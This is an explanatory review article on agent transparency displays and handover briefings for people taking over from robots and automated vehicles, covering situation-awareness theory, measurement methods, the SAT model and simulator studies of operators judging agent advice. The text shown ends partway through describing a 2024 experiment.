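# Agent transparency displays and handover briefings for operators who take over from robots

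## What an operator has to find out when a robot hands over control

Robots and automated vehicles do much of their work alone, but most of them still rely on a person who can step in when something goes wrong. That person may sit in the vehicle, stand next to the machine, or work at a screen in another building. Before they can do anything useful, they have to work out what the machine was doing, why it stopped and what will happen next. Designers can give them an agent transparency display, which shows what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Designers can also prepare a handover briefing for the moment of takeover, such as a picture, a recorded clip, a few lines of text or a spoken sentence. Whether either one helps depends on what the operator doesn't know.

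In an invented example, a mobile robot arm is clearing a table in someone's kitchen. It grips a cup, lifts it a few centimetres, and stops. An operator in an office across town, who has been helping a different robot and has never seen this kitchen, now sees a gripper, a cup and the edge of a table on a screen. The operator can tell little more from the picture than that the arm has stopped. They still have to find out whether the cup was going to the sink or to a person, whether the grip slipped, a joint reached its force limit or the software lost sight of the cup, and whether the wheeled base is still rolling.

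The usual way to sort such questions comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, set out a model of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving what is around you (Level 1), comprehending what it means for the task (Level 2), and projecting what will happen next (Level 3). Attention and working memory limit all of this, which is one reason for not simply putting everything on the screen. The kitchen questions fall out roughly like this:

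| What the operator must learn | In the kitchen | Endsley's level |
|---|---|---|
| Robot state | Gripper closed, arm locked, cup tilting | 1 |
| Last actions | Reached, gripped, lifted, stopped | 1 |
| Goal | Carry the cup to the sink | 2 |
| Cause of the stop | The cup's handle has snagged a lamp cable | 2 |
| What is still moving | The base is creeping forward; a child is walking up | 1 to notice it, 3 to say where it will be |

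The levels are categories and shouldn't be read as a sequence. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked ten people to watch eight road videos and then describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The answers mixed comprehension and prediction freely. The same seems true in the kitchen, where an operator who knows the cup was going to the sink will look at different parts of the image than one who doesn't.

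Goal and cause are harder to fill in than the other rows. A good enough camera can show the state of the arm and the child walking up, but the goal is inside the software and the cause may lie a few seconds in the past. The right remedy also depends on the cause. If the grip is weak, the operator should lower the cup and grip it again, but if a cable has snagged the handle, pulling any further will bring down the lamp. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) states that, after a failure, the system's data must let the operator gather evidence that confirms or excludes possible causes, and so settle on a safe course of action. Displaying one probable cause is not enough to meet this requirement, because the operator also needs the means to rule out the others.

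### Acting first, understanding later

A takeover request is an automated system's signal that a person should take control or decide something for it. Takeover time is the time from this request to the person's first deliberate control input. Time to understanding is measured from the same request until the operator can correctly say what is wrong and what to do. Researchers have measured takeover time far more often because a computer can log it.

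Measured takeover time depends on how researchers define the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on driving and finds two definitions. Some researchers use motor readiness, for example when the hands return to the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, use the first conscious input, measured as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the review found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions have a long right tail, so a system designed around the average gives slower drivers too little time.

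A driver can act before understanding the situation, partly because getting hands to the wheel is largely a reflex, and the time it takes barely changes from one scenario to another. Braking is also a crude action that suits many situations, so a driver can do it without knowing what is going on.

A correct action is weak evidence that the person understood the situation. In an experiment reported in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), 32 people watched animated motorway clips, some of which ended with a stationary car directly ahead. They chose between evading left, evading right, only braking and doing nothing, then rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a top-down view of the road. In one set of clips, a car blocked the left lane, so the only way out was to the right. Participants correctly chose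 right 90 times, but in 31% of those cases they then placed no car in the left lane. Some may have seen the car and forgotten it, since they rebuilt the scene after making the decision and rating the danger. Participants who chose wrongly remembered the blocking car slightly more often, though there were few of them.

A fast takeover is also weak evidence that an operator understands the situation. For the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers tested 97 people in two driving simulators and gave them tasks such as reading magazines, watching a film or playing Tetris while the car drove itself. Phone tasks led to quicker takeovers, but people were also worst at disengaging from them and often kept using the phone as they began to drive. The researchers doubted that these drivers had fully understood what the road required.

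Robots show the same split between takeover time and awareness, though the data are much thinner. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator took manual control of a bolt-tightening robot through a haptic device, a hand controller that passes contact forces back to the user. Over 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to gain effective control of the stopped robot, and 19 trials succeeded. In the other trial, the takeover time was ordinary, but the robot collided with itself and the operator never noticed. The operator lacked Level 1 awareness of the collision even though the interface displayed the robot's full posture throughout.

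Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used field data on semi-autonomous vehicles to find separately how long an intervention took and how long it took to acquire situation awareness. The paper judged that one operator could handle two such robots in desert or woodland. The operator could also be given another task, but this raised the problem of how to keep them aware of the robot.

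### The seven-second figure

People who write about takeovers often say that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness, which is the slower part of a takeover. That figure is less certain than it sounds, so its source is worth checking.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested how well people could reconstruct a traffic scene after watching it briefly. Thirty-four people, mostly men in their twenties, watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway on a monitor. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the surrounding cars on a top-down view and marked whether each was moving faster than, slower than or at the same speed as their own. Errors in the number and position of cars fell as the clips got longer and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Errors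 in relative speed were still falling at 20 seconds.

Starting to watch a clip is a reasonable stand-in for looking up from a phone, but nobody in that experiment was driving or distracted. Participants' knowledge of where the cars were, which is essentially Level 1, levelled off at 7 seconds. They never had to work out why the automation had handed over control. Knowing the layout may also be less useful than knowing the cars' speeds, which takes 20 seconds or more. In the 2020 experiment, people who placed the cars more accurately made no better decisions, while people who judged the speeds better tended to decide better (a correlation of −0.43 between speed error and decision accuracy, short of the study's strict significance threshold).

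A 2016 simulator study by Samuel and colleagues, which the 2017 paper cites, provides some support for this. Drivers in the study needed at least 8 seconds' notice to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as they did when driving themselves. Seven or eight seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for a driver on a simple road. UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems allow the driver 10 seconds before the car brings itself to a stop, only 2 or 3 seconds more than that minimum.

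A seated driver's experience of taking over is a poor guide to a remote operator's. The driver has been in the car all along, so they know the route and the weather, feel the car slow down, hear traffic, and may well have glanced at the road now and then. A remote operator who "drops in", as Mutzenich and colleagues put it, has a limited view on a monitor with weak depth cues and possibly a degraded signal, and hasn't seen what happened in the minute before. Adding more video doesn't always help. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that situation awareness got worse when a rear-view feed was added to the forward camera.

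The remote operator usually has the advantage of time. According to the expert interviews in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the vehicle notifies the operator while it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre; the operator then connects, assesses the situation, and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state, typically a standstill. A stopped car can wait for the operator, but stopping may not be safe for a robot arm holding a tilted cup over a child, and for many robots nobody has established that it is. No equivalent of the 7-second figure exists for the operator of such a robot, and there is little reason to expect a single number because the cause of a stop can vary so much.

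### Seeing through and seeing into

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A system is transparent in the seeing-through sense when the user stops noticing it. Low delay, force feedback and immersive displays let an operator handle a distant object as if no machine were in between. Mutzenich's finding that people made faster and more accurate choices about 360-degree driving videos in a headset than on a screen concerns this kind of transparency. In the seeing-into sense, the interface makes the agent conspicuous so that the user can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

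The kitchen operator wants both kinds of transparency at different moments. They need to know what the arm was doing before they take over, and once they are steering it, they want to forget it is there. From here on, transparency means being able to see the agent's inner workings. The most widely used scheme for designing displays that provide this is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the displayed information into three levels based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

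Timing matters as much as content. A continuous display runs for as long as the agent does, so an operator who is watching can gradually build up a picture and notice when it changes. A handover briefing is for an operator who hasn't been watching. It has to compress the past into a few seconds of reading, looking or listening, and someone or something has to choose what to include, such as a replay of the seconds before the failure. Evidence for continuous displays therefore doesn't automatically apply to handover briefings. The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed fall into three groups, in which people respond to an agent's proposals, supervise it, or only monitor it. None of these groups covers operators who take over after a failure without having watched the agent beforehand.

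After the takeover request, the simulator drivers rarely checked their mirrors. They looked at the road and the speedometer, and some looked to the car's display, which showed only an instruction to take control. The Department for Transport study suggests that details about the reason for the request could help at that point, though it did not test the idea. A briefing might supply those details.

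### How to tell whether someone has understood

The standard instrument is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the operator where the nearest car is, what the robot's goal is and what it will do next. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. Researchers have used SAGAT on the supervisors of automated vehicles for two decades, and *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces* (2005) adapted the questions for that use.

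Critics say, with some justification, that SAGAT tests memory, since an operator with a working screen doesn't need to remember what is on it. Its fixed questions can also miss what people know, so someone well aware of the weather gets no credit if nobody asks about it. But SAGAT scores do track task performance in a number of studies, evidence that most rival measures lack. The method is hard to use in the field because it requires pausing the task, and you can't pause a real street. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers have looked for bodily signals that would reveal awareness without interrupting the work.

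Asking people to rate their own awareness, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) questionnaire, is much easier. But someone who has badly misread the scene may still feel well informed. In one experiment in the 2022 review, transparency improved SAGAT scores but didn't change SART scores. The reviewers suspect that SART measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

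Response time has the weakness already described, and it also depends on which event the experimenter counts as the end of the response. The two simulators in the Department for Transport study used different events. At University College London, drivers took control by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel more than 5 degrees. At Loughborough, they said "Ready to drive" and a researcher pressed a button.

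Eye tracking records where people look, but a person can look straight at a warning without understanding it. The data can also be ambiguous. In one experiment in the 2022 review, longer fixations on a more transparent display were interpreted as extra mental workload, but they might equally mean that people were reading something useful. The common workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It measures how demanding people found the task, whether or not they understood the situation. In one study, a wordier display raised the overall score mainly through the *physical* demand scale, which the paper attributes to the effort of reading.

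Careful experiments therefore combine measures. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) recorded, among other things, victims found, accuracy on a parallel task, reaction time to changes in the situation, workload (NASA-TLX) and trust. Behaviour can also indicate comprehension if the right response depends on understanding the situation. The British simulator drivers met either roadworks, where the right response was to slow down, or clearing congestion, where it was to speed up, so their speed gave some evidence of whether they understood why the car had handed over.

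When an agent gives advice, such as a diagnosis of its own failure, two further numbers matter. The hit rate is the share of the agent's correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of its incorrect advice that they reject. Suppose the kitchen robot offers a diagnosis at each of ten stops, and seven are right and three wrong. One operator accepts six of the right ones and rejects one of the wrong ones, for a hit rate of 86% and a correct rejection rate of 33%. A second, more suspicious operator accepts only four of the right ones but rejects all three wrong ones, for rates of 57% and 100%. A third accepts everything without reading it. All three make the right call seven times out of ten, so overall accuracy can't distinguish them, even though only the second catches every wrong diagnosis. A display that only makes the robot more persuasive will push operators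 towards accepting everything.

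## What the theories say should be shown, and when it should help

The SAT model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where researchers were designing displays for soldiers who work with robots and planning software. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines the model's three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

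The SAT levels concern information about the agent, and a designer can leave one out, unlike Endsley's levels, which concern a person's knowledge of the whole situation and build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its predicted outcome (Level 3). Leaving out Level 2 seems reasonable for someone approving a plan, but it is riskier for someone taking over a stopped robot, because the right remedy depends on why the robot stopped, which is Level 2 information.

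The model is also based partly on the beliefs-desires-intentions account of agents, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, explains that such an agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. The kitchen robot's belief might be that nothing is holding the cup down, its desire to clear the table, and its intention to carry this cup to the sink. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) places desires and intentions at Level 1 and beliefs at Level 2.

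This origin matters when something fails, because a display of the robot's beliefs will include the false ones, and a false belief may be why the robot stopped. The scheme also assumes that the software contains beliefs and goals to display. That may not be true of a learned policy, which is a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

A third source is research on trust in automation, according to which people need to know a system's purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues state that transparency need not raise trust. An operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

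### Transparency in both directions

Four years later the laboratory revised the model for agents that can learn from people or at least take instructions from them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) first links the three levels inside the agent's own decision-making. In its example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Once it picks the tree, it reasons about the obstacles on that route and predicts that it will arrive. Later, on the way to the sign, it gets stuck in mud. Because its prediction has failed, it adopts the new goal of getting out, and its reasoning and predictions change again.

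The revision then gives the operator what the paper calls a "privileged loop" into this process, which lets them change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the prediction. For example, if the agent reports that it planned around three constraints, an operator with better information can tell it to ignore one. The agent should also display its understanding of both its own task and the operator's.

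Here is the kitchen robot with every level filled in. Suppose its software has wrongly concluded that the cup is heavy.

| SAT level | What the robot displays | What the operator could correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1: state, goal, proposed action | Arm stopped, gripper closed, base moving at 2 cm per second; taking the cup to the sink; proposes lifting again with more force | Stop the base; set the cup down instead |
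| 2: reasoning and constraints | Lifting force reached its limit, so the cup is heavier than expected; the cup must stay upright | The cup is light, and a cable has snagged its handle |
| 3: predictions and uncertainty | 80% chance that the second lift succeeds; weight of the cup uncertain; base reaches the table leg in 5 seconds | Lifting harder will bring down the lamp |

Every entry in the middle column accurately reports the state of the software, but the diagnosis is still wrong. The 80% doesn't guard against this error, because the software calculated it assuming that the cup is heavy. The Level 2 entry is the most useful, since the operator can compare "heavier than expected" with a picture that shows a cable. An operator who saw only Levels 1 and 3 would see a plan that looks likely to work.

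Operators can use most of the right-hand column only after they have worked out what went wrong. Two-way transparency should therefore help more with the recovery than with the first seconds of a takeover, except where the operator can ask the robot a question and get a quick answer.

An operator who rejects the robot's diagnosis doesn't necessarily have the right one either. Chen and colleagues list the possible outcomes when an operator accepts or overrides an agent, including one where the agent is wrong and the operator overrides it with an alternative that is also wrong. In the kitchen, an operator would do this by refusing the harder lift and dragging the cup sideways.

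### What the robot knows about the person

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had proposed a broader list from the US Air Force's research office. Four of its items are about what a robot should convey about itself:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and its general rules of conduct, such as when it might override a person.
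- The task model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. A rescue robot that hovers in one place is behaving normally if it is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is probably wrong if it is supposed to be flying home.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. An operator who knows that the robot relies partly on ground sensors, and that someone has tampered with those sensors, can take over the navigation.
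- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Much of this fits into SAT's levels. The larger difference is robot-of-human transparency, Lyons's term for the robot also showing what it has registered about the person. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for each task and how autonomously the robot is currently working. A human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue.

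The teamwork model covers the division of labour, which the 2014 SAT levels leave out and which becomes urgent at a handover. The kitchen operator needs to know whether taking control includes the base or only the arm. If the operator and the robot each assume that the other is steering the base, neither will steer it. The 2018 revision of SAT draws on Lyons to add the division of labour. For the human state model, a remote-assistance system could start with how long the operator has been watching, which is much simpler than emotion. An operator who has just arrived from another robot needs the recent history, unlike one who saw the cup snag.

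Lyons also points out that training can convey some of this information, particularly the intentional and analytical models. Operators would then have less to read on the screen during a takeover, when reading is hardest. For example, an operator who has learned in training that this robot mistakes any resistance for weight will look for a snag when the screen shows "heavier than expected".

Researchers have used Lyons's scheme much less than SAT. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used SAT and one used Lyons's scheme. Alonso and de la Puente (2018) found in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* that few researchers use the term "robot-of-human transparency", although many build robots that infer what a person intends.

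### One label, different information

Even studies that share the SAT model are hard to compare. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review's complaint that researchers disagree about which information belongs to which level. In the five experiments Bhaskara describes, the displays all began with a basic plan or status and then added the agent's reasoning. Next, three added predicted outcomes, one added uncertainty (for instance, that it was unclear how fog would affect speed), and one added when the agent had received its information. The researchers said they followed SAT in only three of the five. Two of those added predictions and then uncertainty as separate steps, while the third went straight to uncertainty. An effect attributed to "Level 3" could therefore come from predictions, uncertainty information, or both.

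The lower levels also aren't clearly separated. One of the five experiments, which didn't use SAT, coloured the routes on its most basic display by the time or energy they would take, which is a prediction. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a display for a robotic mule whose Level 1 version showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, though information about reasoning is supposed to start at Level 2.

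The experimenters aren't entirely to blame, because the 2014 report is inconsistent. It lists the agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. It also describes something close to a handover briefing for a vehicle that has lost contact with its operator. A red cross on the map marks where contact was lost, and lines show where the vehicle was heading, where its program sent it next and where it will go once contact returns. The report puts all of this under Level 2, but by its own definitions the destinations are goals and plans, which belong in Level 1.

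Uncertainty is the hardest item to assign to a level. SAT attaches it to predictions, in Level 3. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a model by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty arises at several levels, beginning with the raw data. Their model fits failures better. For example, the kitchen robot's estimate of the cup's weight is uncertain before the robot predicts anything. The mule's display treated uncertainty the same way, drawing a wider halo around hazards whose locations were less certain.

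The five experiments also raised the level and the amount to read together, because each richer display kept what the simpler one had and added to it. If people do worse with the fullest display, the cause could be either what it added or how much there was in total. None of the five tested the combination that the 2014 report recommends for people in a hurry, Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2. It is safer to compare such studies by the words and pictures on the screen than by the level given in the paper.

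### Why more information can help or hurt

In theory, a display that states the robot's goal saves the operator from having to infer it from the angle of the arm, but finding the text, reading it and matching it to the picture takes time and attention. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, and suggested offsetting some of the rise by having the computer calculate things such as the odds of success. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that extra information may demand more mental effort, but that having it directly available also makes an agent's performance easier to judge. They suggest that the effect on workload may depend on the display's design as well as the amount of information.

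Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put this trade-off into mathematics. They treat an explanation as a lossy compression. Let X be the full detail of a situation, Z the explanation, and Y the thing that the person needs to predict from it. The information-bottleneck method chooses Z to maximise

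I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. I(Y;Z) is the explanation's informativeness about what matters. I(X;Z) is its complexity, meaning how much detail it retains. The weight β sets the price of detail, so a higher β produces a coarser explanation.

Suppose a robot arm can stop for eight equally likely reasons. Four call for lowering the cup and gripping it again, and four call for freeing something first. Naming the exact reason takes 3 bits, but naming the type of remedy takes only 1 bit and is just as useful for choosing what to do. A message saying which of two joints stopped first also takes 1 bit, but it doesn't help the operator choose if each joint stops first for two reasons of each type. However, naming only the remedy leaves the operator nothing to check it against, because a method that keeps only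 the information relevant to the remedy discards the evidence needed to rule out other causes.

To test whether these quantities correspond to anything in people, Sanneman and colleagues ran two online surveys, completed by 51 and 47 people respectively. They excluded six people from the first and two from the second for failed attention checks or missing answers. In the first survey, each square of a 5-by-5 grid carried a reward between −1 and +1. Participants saw a simplified heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the best path they could across the grid, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. In the second survey, a colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained.

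The researchers measured each map's complexity in bits, and its distortion as the average squared error of the best guess at the reward that someone could make from the map. Good maps get less distorted as they get more complex, so using only good maps would have made the effects of complexity and distortion hard to separate. The researchers therefore also made detailed but uninformative maps, which grouped squares by an irrelevant property, such as their column. The table gives the correlations.

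| Reward pattern | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, stepped | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Less distorted maps were clearly associated with better understanding, at least as measured by the ranking task. The evidence that complexity raises workload is weaker. The effect was significant in only one of the four conditions, though it was significant in both surveys once the researchers pooled the two reward patterns and allowed for differences between individuals. Path scores in the colour survey may have been poor because the colour maps were on a separate chart, which participants had to relate to the squares they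 were crossing. The grid maps were on those same squares. Lucky guesses also made the results less clear.

For handovers, this supports the general shape of the trade-off but gives little evidence of its size. Participants had no time limit and took about 20 minutes on one survey and 28 on the other, so the results give no estimate of seconds saved. The method also needed the true reward function to produce its best maps, whereas after a robot failure nobody knows the true cause yet.

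### When a briefing saves time

A small model shows how much depends on the briefing being right. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Without a briefing, the operator takes T0 seconds to understand the failure. A briefing takes r seconds to produce and read. With probability q it is right, and cuts the remaining time to T1. Otherwise it is wrong, and the operator needs the original T0 plus c seconds to discover the mistake and start again. The average saving is

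q(T0 − T1) − (1 − q)c − r

and the briefing saves time whenever this is above zero, which happens when q exceeds (r + c) / (T0 − T1 + c).

Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to infer the situation without a briefing (T0) and 8 seconds with a correct one (T1), a wrong briefing adds 15 seconds (c), and producing and reading the briefing takes 4 seconds (r). A briefing that is right 90% of the time then saves 10.8 seconds of inference on average but loses 1.5 seconds to wrong leads and 4 to production and reading, for a net saving of 5.3 seconds. It breaks even when it is right about 70% of the time. Halving r to 2 seconds, perhaps by preparing the text while the operator's video link connects, lowers the break-even point to about 63%.

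If the cause is obvious from the picture and T0 is only 10 seconds, even a perfect briefing slows the operator down, because it saves 2 seconds and adds 4. Briefings therefore help most when the cause is obscure, but those are probably the cases in which software is most often wrong. The model overstates the benefit of briefings because it treats q and T0 as independent.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest operators take. With a briefing that is 90% accurate, nine operators in ten understand the failure after 12 seconds, and the tenth takes 39. If the base will hit something in 25 seconds, one in ten operators with a briefing won't understand the failure in time, while all of those without one will, because they take 20 seconds.

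The model's most serious omission is harm from a wrong action. It assumes that an operator with a wrong briefing eventually notices and loses only time. An operator who never notices will tell the robot to lift harder after about 12 seconds, which counts as a fast takeover if only time is measured. Suppose each wrong briefing causes, on average, harm equivalent to h seconds of delay. At 90% accuracy, the net saving falls to 5.3 − 0.1h seconds and disappears once h reaches 53. Pulling a lamp down onto a child is far worse than a 53-second delay, so where such mistakes are possible, a briefing needs to be well over 70% accurate.

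## Simulator experiments on supervising agents that explain themselves

In a simulator, experimenters plant the errors in an agent's advice, so they can count how often operators act on wrong advice. That is hard to do with robots in service, because nobody may ever establish which advice was wrong. For more than a decade, researchers have used simulators to test whether people catch more errors when they can see an agent's goals, reasoning and predictions.

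Two designs are especially common. In an approval experiment, software proposes a plan, and the participant accepts it or chooses an alternative. The experimenter makes a fixed share of the proposals wrong and varies how much SAT information comes with each one. In a monitoring experiment, the participant watches a simulated robot work and answers questions about it, but doesn't approve its plans. With the kitchen robot, a participant in an approval experiment would decide whether to allow a second, harder lift, while a participant in a monitoring experiment would say where the cup was going.

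### Watching a robot at work

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) ran a monitoring experiment with 45 college students. The Autonomous Squad Member is a robotic vehicle that travels with a squad of soldiers. On the students' screens, it was a small icon moving along a fixed path, past areas that would hinder or help it. Each student played a soldier who kept the squad informed about what the vehicle was doing.

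One group saw only the vehicle's current status. Another also saw the helpful and hazardous areas, which represented the vehicle's reasoning. A third group saw all of this and the vehicle's projected status and its uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues predicted that situation awareness would rise with each addition, but the groups' answers to the awareness questions didn't differ significantly, and neither did their workload. On one of the trust questionnaires, ratings rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasoning.

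The report's abstract nevertheless concludes that the work demonstrates the potential of such displays to improve situation awareness. The experiment doesn't support that, but it isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because a study with 45 people in three groups can easily miss a moderate effect.

Later experiments with the same vehicle had mixed results, according to van de Merwe and colleagues. In one, people understood the vehicle and predicted its behaviour better when the display included hazards, constraints and uncertainties. In another, adding the factors behind what was already on the screen didn't improve awareness. Participants in these studies also watched for threats in the surroundings, and the review found little evidence that the extra information affected how many they spotted.

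One weakness of monitoring experiments as evidence about takeovers is that participants only watch, so researchers rarely have any performance to measure. According to the review, the effect of transparency in this type of task is unclear.

### Choosing plans for several vehicles

The results are more encouraging when people have a decision to make. In the US military research project IMPACT, participants defended a base with a fleet of air, ground and water vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best one. The displays added the agent's reasoning, and then its predictions, using text boxes, cog-shaped graphics and icons of varying opacity.

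*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first of the two main experiments. People who saw more of the agent's reasoning and predictions accepted more of its correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. Neither the NASA-TLX nor eye tracking showed any extra workload. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment, in which people again made more correct decisions when the agent was more transparent.

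The fullest IMPACT displays also showed uncertainty about the environment, such as the effect of fog. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites the IMPACT experiments as evidence that showing uncertainty can raise hit rates. But *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) reports that it could lower trust and perceived usability. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

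The effect of these displays on decision time is less clear. Tatasciore and colleagues cite both IMPACT experiments as showing that the displays did not slow decisions, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues record no change in one and slower responses in the other. Neither reading suggests that the additional information saved time.

### When a reason helps and a time stamp doesn't

Two experiments reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) show how much a small change in an explanation can matter. Each had 60 participants, with an average age of about 21. They supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone as it travelled through a simulated town. When the convoy neared a possible hazard, software called RoboLeader recommended a detour. Participants could check the recommendation independently against a commander's text messages, which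 reported whether the hazard was real or had cleared. They also had to look for threats on camera feeds and answer questions about the situation.

RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions, and 6 of them were wrong. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw the reason for it, and some saw both, along with how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information it used. In the first experiment, the map marked possible hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also marked them on the detour, and the explanations covered both routes and how RoboLeader had weighed them.

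The table gives the averages. The percentages come from the mean numbers of errors that Wright and colleagues report.

| Map and message | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Correct decisions (of 18) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only: recommendation | 93% | 46% | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| Current route only: plus reason | 91% | 81% | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Current route only: plus reason and age | 94% | 56% | 14.7 | 8.1 |
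| Both routes: recommendation | 69% | 83% | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Both routes: plus reason | 68% | 85% | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Both routes: plus reason and age | 74% | 75% | 13.4 | 12.5 |

In the first experiment, giving reasons for recommendations reduced the average number of wrong ones people accepted from 3.25 out of 6 to 1.14, with no significant change in hit rate or decision time. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Reasons probably helped because people could check them. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of fog and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the mistake is easy to see.

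Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues suspect that the age made the message ambiguous, since a six-hour-old report may or may not still be true. This is a warning for handover briefings, where time stamps are an obvious thing to include. It may be safer to spell out what the age implies, for example that the camera lost sight of the cup four seconds ago and the cup may have moved since.

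In the second experiment, giving reasons did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong advice. Even people who saw only the recommendation rejected 83% of the wrong advice, presumably because they could check it against the fuller map. But they also rejected nearly a third of the right advice, and they took about three seconds longer per decision than the equivalent group in the first experiment. They seem to have become more suspicious but no more accurate. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the two had different participants.

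Relying on the ratings would have misled a designer. In the first experiment, the people who saw reasons without ages made the best decisions but gave the system the lowest scores for trust and usability (41 out of 56 for usability, against 47 from those who saw only the recommendation). Perhaps people who notice an agent's mistakes like it less.

### Why people agree more with a transparent adviser

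Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeated and varied a single approval task for several years, so their results are easier to compare than most. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 undergraduates choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the importance of each measure varied by mission. One to three conditions, such as rain, also changed the figures.

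Software called the Recommender presented the vehicle it rated higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Its recommendation was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to choose. The low-transparency display showed how the Recommender ranked the measures by importance. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each measure, bar graphs of the scores, and symbols for the conditions it had taken into account.

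An attentive participant could therefore see the Recommender's mistakes. If it had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol would appear on the map but not on its graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the number on the graph would be wrong. The experimenters also included harmless mistakes in a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that people couldn't do well by rejecting every plan with a visible error.

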